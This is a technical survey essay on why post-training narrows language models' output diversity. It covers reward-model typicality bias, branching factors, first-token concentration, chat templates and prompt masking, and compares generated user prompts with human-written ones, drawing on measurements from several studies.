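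The formula describes training that runs to completion, but real training usually stops sooner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, and its optimum has the same form.

The formula leaves the relative probabilities of two answers unchanged if their rewards are equal, but reward models seldom give equally good answers exactly the same score. Even random scoring errors narrow the distribution. Suppose a request has many thousands of equally good and equally likely answers, and the reward model's errors are unrelated to style and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the effective number of answers falls by a factor of about seven.

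In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such errors. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and compared the averages with scores from six reward models. The scores agreed less with people's ratings when the answers were of similar quality. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any score correlates poorly with ratings that hardly vary.

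### Raters who prefer familiar text

Errors in one consistent direction would narrow the distribution more predictably. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias: they favour text that resembles what they have read before. They cite psychological research showing that people like familiar things more and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They write the reward as:

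$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's real quality. The second uses the base model's probability as a measure of how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the request, so it cancels out. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

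Among equally good answers, post-training makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power $\gamma$. Because $\gamma$ is above 1, this is the same as applying a low temperature, $1/\gamma$, to whole answers.

Applying the exponent $\gamma$ to whole answers has a different effect from lowering the temperature on the first word. Suppose a model asked for a joke begins with "Why" 30% of the time and then always tells the same joke. Otherwise it begins with "What" and tells one of ten jokes, each with a probability of 7%. If $\gamma$ is 2, the "Why" joke rises to 65%, because it is the most likely single joke. A temperature of 0.5 on the first word would instead cut it to 16%, because "What" is the more likely word. Typicality bias therefore favours predictable answers, even when they start with a less common word.

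To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 and 0.65. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than one that was a standard deviation less typical.

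In four other preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred answers in one of those datasets.

Based on these tests, raters probably prefer typical text, but the tests don't show that this preference is a bias. Of two answers rated equally correct, the more probable one may be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it.

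The strength of the effect is even less certain. The formula applies $\alpha$ to the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token. Inserting 0.57 into the formula with $\beta$ at 0.1 gives a $\gamma$ of 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution extremely. For a 200-token answer, however, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of only about 0.003 on the total, so $\gamma$ is about 1.03. At that power, the share of rare words in the letters sentence falls only from 10% to about 8%.

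The narrowing would be greater for shorter answers. For a 20-token joke, $\gamma$ would be about 1.29, and the rare words' share would fall to about 1%. If the fitted value holds at every length, typicality bias could explain much of why assistants repeat the same few jokes, but little of the narrowing in long answers.

### Measurements at each stage

The bias also can't explain narrowing that occurs before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured variety at successive stages of Tulu 3, an open family of assistants built from Llama 3.1. They had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems and converted each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of texts written for the same request. The score fell by more than half during supervised fine-tuning, and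 preference training cut what remained by about half. Some of the first drop may have been useful, since a base model that has not learned to follow instructions often wanders off the subject.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, tested a different family of 7-billion-parameter models: the base model Mistral, a fine-tuned version, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. The models answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Liu measured the average entropy per token in one answer to each question. Liu also sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1, grouped those that shared many two-letter sequences, and counted the groups to measure how many distinct answers the model gave.

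| Models | Measure | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B (Zhang and colleagues) | Diversity of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Zephyr 7B (Liu) | Entropy per token | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
| Zephyr 7B (Liu) | Distinct answers out of ten | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 8B (Liu) | Distinct answers out of ten | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

In Zephyr, the branching factor (the number of plausible next tokens) fell from 3.2 to 2.2, mostly during preference training. The number of groups formed by ten answers fell only 14%, compared with 34% for entropy, although Liu describes the variety between answers as collapsing. That count may understate the loss of variety, because it can't exceed ten and the base model was already close to that limit.

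The word "collapse" fits Alibaba's Qwen3-14B better. Its base version averaged 9.26 distinct answers out of ten, and its assistant version averaged 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Sampling with top-p at 0.9 instead of without truncation raised the assistant's figure to 33.5%. Alibaba hasn't released a version from between the two steps, so outsiders can't tell which one caused the drop in distinct answers.

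The same model family can look narrow or varied depending on the test. A larger Tulu 3 model lost three quarters of its diversity on poems, while the final 8B model lost almost none on factual questions. Poems counted as alike if they matched in meaning, but answers had to match in spelling. The 8B model had also trained on tasks with checkable answers, which may have changed its variety. A low $\beta$ doesn't determine the outcome either, because Zephyr and Tulu 3 both used 0.1.

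### Varied wording with the same content

A model can keep most of its entropy per token while its answers become more alike. The total entropy of an answer is the sum of the entropies at its steps. If each answer has one meaning, the total also splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Average entropy per token mostly reflects wording, so it can stay high even when the content doesn't vary. For example, a model that always recommends the same novel, but words its 200-token answer freely, might have an entropy of 0.776 nats per token. That adds up to 155 nats, so practically no two answers are identical. A model that picks one of ten novels at random and recites a fixed 200-token paragraph about it has more varied content, but its entropy is only 2.3 nats in total, or 0.012 per token.

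Liu found signs of this narrowing in the assistant version of Qwen3-14B across all 790 TruthfulQA questions. Grouping by two-letter sequences put all ten answers to a question in one group for 40% of the questions, and grouping by embeddings did so for 79%. On 322 questions, the answers differed in wording but the embeddings grouped them together. For example, when asked what happens to a person who eats watermelon seeds, a model answered in various ways that the seeds pass through harmlessly.

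The 79% is a rough estimate because it depends on how similar two answers' embeddings must be for the answers to count as the same. In a smaller test with another assistant, raising the required similarity from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the share of single-answer questions from 78% to 14%. Still, the pattern agrees with the Olmo stories described earlier, which became more varied in wording and more alike in meaning.

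Liu calculated the entropy figures from the ten most likely tokens at each step, so they barely reflect what happened to rare words. The figures also come from answers generated by always choosing the most likely token, and these may differ from answers produced by random sampling.

### Sameness within and between models

Jiang and colleagues studied sameness on a larger scale in a paper that won a best-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They selected 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between the answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

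Different models sometimes gave identical answers. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request naturally share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline by comparing pairs of Jiang and colleagues' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8 in a test with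 min-p sampling, so the models do repeat their ideas, but the 0.8 threshold exaggerates how much.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that the river was an extreme example, because time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river appeared in 90% of the original time metaphors they examined and in 80% of a new set from 15 recent models. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a sample of human writers might favour it too. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers their paid participants submitted. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

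Neither study traces the sameness to post-training. Jiang and colleagues list shared training data and training on other models' output among the possible causes. The exponent in the typicality formula suggests another possible cause. Suppose two base models each compare time to a river in 40% of their metaphors and to six other things in 10% each. They choose the same comparison 22% of the time. If preference training cubes those probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the river's share rises to 91% in both models and they agree 84% of the time, even if neither was trained on the other's output. Nobody has tested whether preference training has this effect.

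### Comparing the output with its human source

A direct way to measure narrowing is to compare a model's output with human writing of the kind it learned from. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) did this with reviews of 742 books. For each book, they took ten reviews from Goodreads, asked models for ten more, and used a program to label each review positive or negative. The table gives the share of books whose reviews averaged above 0.95, meaning that practically every review was positive.

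| Source of reviews | Books with almost only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 (base) | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (supervised fine-tuning and preference training) | 82.1% |

The base model came close to the human figure, so most of the narrowing happened in post-training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote almost entirely positive reviews of every book. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and these examples already reflected ChatGPT's preference training, so Vicuna isn't an intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat.

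Wu and colleagues also discarded generated reviews with high perplexity, to remove incoherent text. This filter may also have removed some unusual but sensible reviews. It is unlikely to explain the gap between the models, since at a temperature of 1 it discarded almost none of Llama 2 Chat's reviews.

### How much of the narrowing is wanted

Developers post-train models partly to narrow their output distributions. If half of a base model's answers are wrong or off-topic, removing them halves the effective number of answers without losing anything a user would want. In the formula for the optimum, the true-quality term produces this narrowing.

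Wu and colleagues compared solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with human solutions to 100 easy competition programming problems. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and they ran faster and used less memory. But even among correct solutions, the models used a narrower range of algorithms than the humans did. Fewer errors can't explain that difference, though a preference for efficient algorithms could. Getting the efficient solution every time helps an individual programmer, but if many programmers receive near-identical code, they may also share its security flaws.

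Wanted and unwanted narrowing are easier to tell apart when every answer is equally good. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas, even though no state is a better answer than another.

Consistency also makes wrong answers harder to detect. One way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. Liu found that this method did no better than chance on the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers fell into one group, because the model repeated its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers.

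Highly rated text need not be typical text. Tan and colleagues derive a trade-off between the two from the same optimum. Taking logarithms of the formula shows that an answer's log-probability under the new model is its log-probability under the old one, plus its reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant. In a large batch of answers sampled from the new model, the average log-probability under that model is almost certain to be close to a fixed value, minus its entropy. So for a batch of $N$ answers:

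$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_n) + \frac{1}{\beta N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(y_n) \approx \text{constant}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one batch has an average reward 0.2 higher than another, the higher-reward batch must have an average log-probability about 2 lower under the starting model. Its answers are then typically about seven times less probable under that model than the other batch's.

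The typicality argument concerns how training shifts the whole distribution, while the trade-off compares batches from a model that has finished training, so the two are compatible. Both averages also settle towards fixed values as batches grow, which leaves only small chance differences between very large batches. A developer can still move along the trade-off by changing the decoding rule, which Tan and colleagues show controls how much reward the output gives up for probability under the starting model. The reward in their equation is the reward model's score, so any bias that model has towards familiar wording counts as quality.

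## Why the narrowing is greatest at the opening

When a model answers the same request a hundred times, it draws the first token of every answer from the same distribution, because the text before that token is identical. If that distribution has only one plausible word, all hundred answers begin the same way. From the second token on, the distributions start to differ, because each one also depends on the words already in that answer. Even if the model has only one plausible word for the fiftieth token of each answer, that word can be different in all hundred, because different text precedes it.

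Post-training narrows the distributions for the first few tokens more than those for later tokens, and this difference is lost in an average over the whole answer. For example, Liu measured a 34% fall in entropy per token in Zephyr, but that figure is an average over answers of up to 100 tokens.

### The branching factor at each position

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, followed the branching factor through a text. For each prompt, they drew 50 outputs at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9. They calculated the entropy of the truncated distribution at every step and took the exponential of the average:

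$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t\right)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$, averaged over the samples. A branching factor of $B$ over $N$ tokens is equivalent to choosing among $B^N$ equally likely texts. For long outputs, the researchers replaced the entropy with the average negative log-probability of the tokens drawn, which takes less computation and approaches the same value as the text gets longer. They repeated the calculation for every five tokens to see where in the text the choice narrows.

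Truncation makes these figures smaller than those for the full distribution. In the letters sentence, the branching factor is 8.6 with all words included and 3.5 after top-p at 0.9 removes the 1,000 rare words. The measure therefore reflects the choice among fairly likely words but not the loss of rare ones.

Yang and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with banned words, and prompts made of random strings. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the assistants. At the start of the text it was up to about ten times as high, at 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an assistant. An appendix gives these two numbers as averages, so they are only a rough guide to the largest gaps.

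A tenfold gap at each token multiplies over an opening. If the base model has 12 effective choices at each of the first four tokens, it has 12 × 12 × 12 × 12, or about 20,700, effective openings. With 1.2 effective choices at each token, the assistant has about two. The real number of choices changes from token to token, so these totals show only the scale of the difference.

Even "about two" can overstate the variety. A model has a branching factor of 1.2 when it gives one token a probability of 95.5% and another 4.5%. After four such choices, 83% of answers open with the same four tokens.

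The gap between base models and assistants is widest at the start because a base model begins with many options and loses them gradually, while an assistant has few from the first word. In most of the tests, the branching factor fell as the text grew for both kinds of model. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a text with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own words.

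Cao and colleagues found that base models' entropy instead rises over long passages, as odd tokens build up. Top-p sampling at 0.9 discards many of those tokens, which may explain the difference.

The training step that causes the most narrowing differs between models. On story writing, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 by 42%, and preference training cut it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the cuts were 15% and 26%. These are averages over whole stories, so they don't show which step narrowed the opening.

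An average also doesn't show where in a text the variety lies. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that write texts of two tokens. The first model picks between two tokens at each step. The second picks among four tokens for its first, which determines its second. Both can write four texts and have a branching factor of 2, but all of the second model's variety is in its first token. User requests may be closer to the second case than answers are, because a first word such as "Summarize" or "Translate" settles much of what follows. Yang and colleagues tested only answers and continuations, so the branching factor for a model writing a user's request could be quite different from 1.2.

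### Narrow paths in the base model

Yang and colleagues argue that post-training narrows a model's output mostly by changing how an answer starts, rather than by teaching the model new, predictable ways of writing. They say the base model already writes predictably after such a start.

Earlier work found that base models and assistants disagree at few positions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took an assistant's answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. *Nudging* (2024) used a similar method on three pairs of models and looked for positions where the assistant's token was not among the base model's top three. More than 80% of these positions were among the 11% where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5. The two models therefore disagree mainly where the base model is uncertain, as it often is at the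 start of an answer. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the differences between base models and assistants fade as the text gets longer.

Yang and colleagues used this pattern to steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The base model wrote the answers, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and the branching factor fell quickly, though more slowly on exam questions.

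Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, changed the opening of a text without changing the model. They gave base models the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and collected 100 continuations from each. Llama 3.1's comparisons were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the same model compared time to a river in 87% of continuations. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The effect was weaker for other topics. The most common comparison for hope appeared in about a third of continuations, and the most common one for nostalgia appeared in 16% to 31%.

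Changing the opening can therefore narrow what follows even if the rest of the model stays the same. Suppose a base model begins 1% of its answers with a friendly phrase like this one. It picks the river 87% of the time after that phrase and 10% of the time after any other opening, so rivers appear in about 11% of its answers. If post-training raised the phrase's share to 95% and changed nothing else, rivers would appear in 83%.

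Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can create a preference that the base model lacks. They trained the Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, then added a single metaphor for each of their five topics. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its outputs. When it compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model never learned it. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies convergence without introducing it, but this holds only when there are few such examples. The model did learn the food comparison for time after five to seven copies, and large training sets can easily contain that many similar examples.

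If the narrow paths "already exist" in the base model, it is also unclear how they got there. Recent pretraining data may include text written by chatbots, so a base model could have learned from it what usually follows "Happy to help". Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to converge, but they did not examine pretraining data. The most common comparison for a topic also sometimes changed between the base model and Meta's assistant version. A base model probably has several narrow paths, and post-training helps determine which one the assistant takes.

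### The first token in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues measured five tokens at a time, so their results don't separate the first token from the other four. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examines the first token alone, in models that solve maths problems. It defines this as the first meaningful token of the response, after any spaces and control markers, which is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To".

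For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability. They then forced the model to begin with the token at a given rank, let it finish normally, and checked the answer. The table shows averages over a set of school-level word problems.

| Assistant model | Probability of the top first token | Probability of the 20th | Correct after the top token | Correct after the 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
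| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.9% | 1 in 8,100 | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.3% | 1 in 77,000 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 77.3% | 1 in 18 million | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.4% | 1 in 265,000 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 99.5% | 1 in 3.1 million | 96.7% | 96.6% |

The models almost never begin an answer with the 20th most likely token, yet they solve nearly as many problems after it. Gemma gives its most likely first token a probability of 99.5%, so about five answers in a thousand would begin with another token.

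Gemma's base model had a much flatter distribution over first tokens, and its accuracy depended more on which one it used, falling from 70.0% after the most likely token to 55.3% after the 20th most likely. Post-training strengthened the preference for one opening while making the choice almost irrelevant to accuracy. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training did this.

The first token also affects the rest of the answer. Kim and No removed the first token from each answer and measured how much the remaining text varied in meaning. Answers that all began with the 20th-ranked token were more varied than answers from ordinary sampling. Answers that began with tokens drawn evenly from the top 20 were the most varied.

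Reinforcement learning made the concentration worse, steadily raising the probability of the top first token. In the method Kim and No studied, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and a program scores them. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one.

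Kim and No attribute the narrowing at the opening to the most common first token having the most chances to appear in successful attempts. This explanation is incomplete because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight attempts share a first token, the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. The favoured token's slightly higher accuracy could still raise its probability over many steps. Training on later tokens can also change the first token's probability, because all positions share the same network.

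A higher temperature barely helps. At a temperature of 2, the 20th token's probability in Qwen2.5-7B rises only to about 0.18%, so it would appear in about 1.4% of groups of eight. The higher temperature also adds randomness to every later step of the calculation.

Kim and No's fix, called REFT, changes only the first token of each attempt. It takes the model's 20 most likely first tokens, picks four at random with equal probability, and starts a quarter of the attempts with each. In three runs on each of three models, REFT raised average accuracy on harder competition problems by 3.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The probability of the most likely first token also stayed roughly level during training instead of climbing.

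The comparison of REFT with similar changes used Qwen2.5-3B and the school-level problems. Accuracy for the same method varied by about 0.3 points between training runs.

| Change to the training attempts | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.53% | 98.64% |
| REFT | 86.28% | 99.39% |
| Temperature of 2 on the first token only | 85.59% | 98.56% |
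| REFT's method at the second token | 85.29% | 98.48% |
| REFT's method at the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens | 85.37% | 97.95% |

Every change improved accuracy on a single attempt, but only REFT also improved the chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts. The differences in the last column are only a few problems, so the first column is stronger evidence that the first position is the best place to add variety.

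These results carry over only partly to models that write user requests. All samples of a request also start from one shared distribution, so if a few first words were much more likely than the rest, openings would repeat in the same way. But forcing an unlikely first word would probably change a request more than a maths solution, because "First" and "Let" are nearly interchangeable ways to begin a solution, while "Summarize" and "My" begin different kinds of request. No program can check whether the resulting request is correct, either. REFT's gains are in accuracy on maths and code, and Kim and No did not test whether the trained models give users more varied openings.

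### How the chat template shapes the opening

Assistants usually receive a conversation inside a chat template, which adds markers showing whose turn it is. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, so the model sees the same marker just before the first word of every answer, both in post-training and in use.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five assistant models the same requests with the full template and as bare text, and measured how much the answers varied. The answers to bare text varied more in 41 of 45 comparisons. For continuations of short stories, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's variety score rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it.

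In one test, the researchers asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. Without the template, the items covered sports, health, politics and other subjects. With it, nearly all were about science. Of their tasks, this is the closest to generating user requests, because the model has to choose the subject itself. They counted topics, not first words, so the test shows that the content narrowed but not whether the openings repeated.

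One intermediate version of the template kept the layout but replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, and another kept only the plain words "user:" and "assistant:". Both restored some variety, but less than the bare request did. The special markers are therefore only part of the cause, and even plain-text speaker labels narrow the output. The models' entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template, so at least some of the narrowing happens early in the answer.

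Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the template. A higher score in the variety columns means the stories differed more in meaning.

| Format in training | Format in use | Variety, r/WritingPrompts | Variety, short everyday stories | Maths problems solved | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 0.36 | 39% | 31% |
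| Template | Bare request | 0.55 | 0.47 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare request | Bare request | 0.53 | 0.40 | 44% | 31% |

The untrained base model solved 26% of the maths problems and followed 18% of the instructions. The model in the second row did slightly worse, so removing the template seems to switch off much of what fine-tuning taught. Some of the variety it regained probably comes from a return to the base model's behaviour. The model trained on bare requests kept its skills and still wrote more varied stories, though the gain was small for everyday stories. The template therefore seems to cause some of the narrowing, but less than the results of removing it from a finished assistant suggest.

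Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, saw the same effect in fourteen other models. With the template, most of the models' metaphors about time involved a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Kwon and Zou judged this from a plot of the answers' embeddings and gave no counts. Given only "Let's think step by step", the models often asked the user what to think about when the template was present, but continued the text when it was absent.

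Removing the template can make the text worse. When Kwon and Zou gave models short, neutral prompts without it, 10.3% of the Qwen models' outputs and 1.9% of DeepSeek's got stuck repeating a phrase. Studies disagree about how the template affects overall quality. Yun and colleagues used a reward model as a judge, and it gave higher scores to answers written with the template, while *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the template lowered both quality and variety. AI assistants wrote many of the answers used to train reward models, so these models may score the style that the template brings out more highly.

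## Generated prompts compared with prompts people write

Developers use generated requests to train and test assistants. Sometimes a model, called a simulated user, plays the user through a whole conversation. Human-written requests are expensive to collect, and companies that publish their models often don't release the requests used to train them.

A developer can generate user requests by asking the assistant for one ("Write a message that someone might send to a chatbot") or by having the model write the user's turn of the conversation. In the first case, the request is an assistant answer and has the same narrow range of openings as other answers. Post-training narrows the assistant's answers directly but usually does not train the user's turn.

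### The turns that fine-tuning skips

A conversation in the fine-tuning data contains a request and an answer, and the training program normally calculates the loss only on the answer. Developers call this prompt masking. If $A$ is the set of token positions in the assistant's answers, the loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The probability of every answer token still depends on the request. But the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the request itself, so it wouldn't correct a model that gave the request's first word a probability of one in a million. The model's predictions of the request still shift during training, but nothing in the loss keeps those shifts in line with how people write.

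Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Synthesis*, tested whether masking matters when a model has to write requests. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on about 15,000 conversations, once with masking and once without. They gave each version only the text "User:" and let it write both the request and the answer. They then added the generated conversations to the original ones and trained a smaller model, Phi-mini, on the mixture. The table shows Phi-mini's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

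| Training data for the smaller model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original conversations only | 45.6 |
| With conversations from the masked generator | 45.4 |
| The same, after filtering | 45.2 |
| With conversations from the unmasked generator | 45.7 |
| The same, after filtering | 47.2 |

The filter removed texts with repeated words and most code. Only the unmasked, filtered data helped, by about 1.5 points averaged over two runs. Chen and colleagues also found that the masked generator's requests were less similar to those in the original data, as expected from a model that was never trained to predict them. The experiment supports the masking explanation for the quality of generated requests, but it provides little evidence about their variety because Chen and colleagues did not count words or openings.

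Training the generator on more data didn't help. When Chen and colleagues started with 300,000 original conversations, a generator trained on 15,000 of them raised the smaller model's score slightly, from 53.7 to 54.3, and one trained on all of them lowered it to 53.0. The researchers think the larger training set made the generator copy existing requests too closely.

### Two early ways of generating requests

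Masking can't be the whole explanation, because assistants can still write passable requests in the user's turn. The best-known demonstration is *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which gave Llama 3 assistants only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continued with a request, which is what normally follows the marker, and then answered it. *Magpie* collected about 4 million request-and-answer pairs this way, without any handwritten examples.

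Xu and colleagues note that the method works even when developers masked the requests in training, and they suggest that models retain some memory of the requests. Models may also have learned to write requests in pretraining, since the web contains many forum questions.

An earlier method, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), used a base model and many examples. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand and gave GPT-3 lists of eight tasks to continue, each with six human-written tasks and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. They rejected a new task if its ROUGE-L similarity to any existing one was 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The process produced 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had both a suitable input and a correct answer.

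A filter of this kind removes near-copies but can keep prompts that share an opening. "Write a story about a heron" and "Write a story about a weir" share five of their six words in the same order, for a similarity of 0.83, so the filter would reject the second. "Write a short poem about a heron in winter" has a similarity of only 0.53 to "Write a story about a weir", so the filter would keep both, although both begin "Write a".

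There is little evidence that either method gives varied requests. Xu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their requests on a map and found that they covered the area of three other generated datasets. Such a map shows the range of topics but not how often each one comes up. Removing the duplicates from the 10,000 requests in which Gemma repeated itself about *Pride and Prejudice* would barely change the area they cover. Xu and colleagues also compared their data only with other generated data, not with requests that people type.

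Wang and colleagues used a parser to find the main verb and its object in each instruction, which worked for 26,559 of them. The twenty most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, form at most 80 verb–object pairs. These pairs made up 14% of all the instructions and about 28% of those the parser could handle. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of diversity, but without the same count for human instructions, it is hard to say whether 14% is high or low.

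### Measuring how prompts begin

Published counts of openings are scarce. The verb count in *Self-Instruct* is close to one, because an instruction often starts with its main verb. The main comparisons of generated and human prompts measure vocabulary, meaning or behaviour instead. Counting openings is easy, though, and it could go like this:

1. Collect $N$ human prompts, with no more than one from each person. Have the model write $N$ prompts on the same topics and for the same kinds of task.
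2. Put everything in lower case, remove the punctuation and keep the first few words of each prompt.
3. Count how many prompts share each opening, and calculate the three measures below for both sets.
4. Draw a second set of human prompts and compare it with the first, to find out how much two human samples differ by chance.

The simplest measure is the share of prompts that use one of the ten commonest openings. The others are the entropy of the openings, $H$, and the chance that two prompts picked at random begin alike, $C$. If $n_i$ prompts use opening $i$:

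$$H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\ln\frac{n_i}{N}, \qquad C = \sum_i \frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose we have twenty prompts of each kind and look at the first two words. The counts are invented.

| First two words | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| can you | 9 | 3 |
| write a | 6 | 4 |
| i need | 3 | 2 |
| how do | 1 | 2 |
| help me | 1 | 0 |
| nine other openings, once each | 0 | 9 |

With so few prompts, the top three openings are more useful to compare than the top ten. They account for 90% of the generated prompts and 45% of the human ones. The entropy of the openings is 1.30 for the generated prompts and 2.42 for the human ones. Taking the exponential, as for the branching factor, gives 3.7 and 11.2 effective openings. Two generated prompts chosen at random begin alike 28% of the time, and two human prompts 5.8% of the time.

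The chance that a generated prompt and a human prompt begin alike is 15% here. That is higher than the chance for two human prompts, so this model is overusing openings that people also like. If it overused openings that people don't use, the chance of a generated prompt beginning like a human one would be near zero.

Twenty prompts are far too few for a reliable comparison. If one of the nine people with a unique opening had written "write a" instead, the human figure would rise from 5.8% to 7.9%. Both sets should also be the same size. As a sample grows, new openings appear, so entropy tends to rise and the share held by the top ten tends to fall. The expected value of $C$ is the same at any size, so it is the safest of the three measures when the sets differ in size.

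The number of opening words compared also matters. One word is too few, because "can you" and "can herons swim" would count as the same opening. With eight or ten words, nearly every human prompt is unique, so the measure only detects copies. Results for one, three and five words would show most of what the measure can detect.

Getting the human baseline right is harder than doing the arithmetic, because people repeat themselves too, often by pasting the same template many times. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and were left with 384,336, about a fifth fewer. A researcher who cleans the human data this way has to clean the generated data by the same rule, or the human prompts will look too varied relative to the generated ones.

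People's habits also change. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite, more fragmentary and less likely to state outright what the user wanted done. The last of these changes was the largest, at 14.9 percentage points. A model that perfectly imitated users from 2023 would therefore not match users from 2025. If people are using "write a" less often, comparing a model that still uses it with old prompts would make the model look more human than it is.

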